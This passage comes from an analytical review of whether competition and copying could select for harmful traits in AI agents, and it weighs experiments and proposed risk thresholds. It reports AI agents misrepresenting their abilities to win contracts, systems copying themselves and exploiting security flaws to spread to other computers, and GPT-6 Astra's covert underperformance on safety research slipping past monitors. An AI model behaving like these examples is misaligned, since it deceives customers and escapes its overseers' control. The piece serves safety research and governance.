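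In *Evolving Deception* (Ying et al., 2026), agents bid against each other for contracts, then reflected on their results and rewrote their own instructions. According to Pilgrim and colleagues' summary, the agents learned to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. Unlike the agents in the token market, they could adapt their strategies to what had worked, so the harmful trait spread through changes to each agent's instructions, without dishonest agents having to replace honest ones.

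The same competition may favour cooperation in some models and discourage it in others. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had language models play a game in which agents could give resources to each other. After each of ten generations, the more successful half survived and passed on advice to new agents. Cooperation increased among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those based on GPT-4o, while Gemini 1.5 gave inconsistent results. However, the experiment had no control without selection, so some of the change may have come from how the models wrote new strategies.

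### Who controls copying?

Hendrycks expects people to lose control of which AI systems multiply, while Boudry thinks people still have that control and can keep it for some time. The experiments provide little evidence on this, because researchers decided when agents competed and how successful ones would be copied or changed. The results show what selection can do once such a process exists, but not whether AI could start one without people.

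Müller and colleagues cite more relevant evidence in their reply. In tests, AI systems have copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and have exploited security weaknesses to copy themselves onto other computers. These results make it harder to dismiss feral AI as science fiction. But evolution also requires the copies to keep running, to differ in ways that later copies inherit, and to multiply at different rates because of those differences.

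Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking for these conditions directly. An assessment would ask whether an AI system can:

- create new instances of itself;
- pass on prompts, memories, tools or code;
- vary what it passes on, for example by rewriting or fine-tuning it;
- face selection, through rewards, sales or the evasion of controls;
- reach the outside world, for example through a web browser or cloud computing account.

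Developers would keep records of each system's ancestry and prohibit agents from renting computing power or deploying themselves without supervision. An auditor could then check some of the facts in dispute. A system with none of the five abilities is firmly under breeder conditions, while one with all five could form a lineage of its own.

### Can buyers see the harmful trait?

The experiments are the most direct evidence on this question. In the token market, the buyer paid for wrong answers as readily as for right ones, so a seller could save by writing less and lose nothing if its answers were wrong. In the market with fines for mistakes, the buyer in effect checked every answer, and accuracy improved.

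The two sets of results also suggest that buyers may not need to catch every mistake to favour careful agents. By the last round, agents in the accuracy market used 443 tokens per problem, while those in the token market used 160. The careful agents therefore used 283 more tokens per problem, but their error rate was 84 percentage points lower. If a market charged one unit per token and also fined agents for mistakes, a fine of more than 283 / 0.84, or about 337 units, would favour the careful agents. With a fine of 500 units, the buyer would have to catch about two thirds of the mistakes. This estimate assumes that the agents would behave as they did in the separate markets.

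Ely and Szentes's model leads to a much gloomier conclusion because it allows faults of any size. A fault too small to notice can spread, followed by another small one. In the experiment, the harmful trait was large and easy to measure, so even imperfect checking could reverse the direction of selection.

Boudry argues that selection works against deception, because developers retrain models that they catch deceiving people. But this pressure affects only the deception they catch, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance on safety research. Deceptive behaviour that increases sales is especially likely to survive if customers never discover it, and a company that measures only sales has no reason to look for it.

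### Can developers afford to select against it?

A developer may knowingly keep a harmful trait if removing it would let a rival win. Hendrycks expects competition to create this pressure, as do Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Boudry and Friederich think that liability, regulation and customers' concern for safety can reverse it, as they did in aviation. The pressure therefore depends as much on what a developer would lose by removing the trait as on how many competitors it has.

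The experiments give rough estimates of that cost. In El and Zou's sales setting, a developer that gave up all its model's gains from the training would return to its original sales, about 6% below the new level. Honesty would probably cost less than that, because some of the gain may have come from better writing. A fine for deceptive marketing, or a premium that customers paid for honesty, could offset a loss of that size.

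Whether a developer would accept the loss depends on its finances and its rivals. A company with large profits might easily give up 6% of sales, while a startup close to bankruptcy might not survive the same loss. None of the experiments included developers who could see the harm and decide whether removing it was worth the cost.
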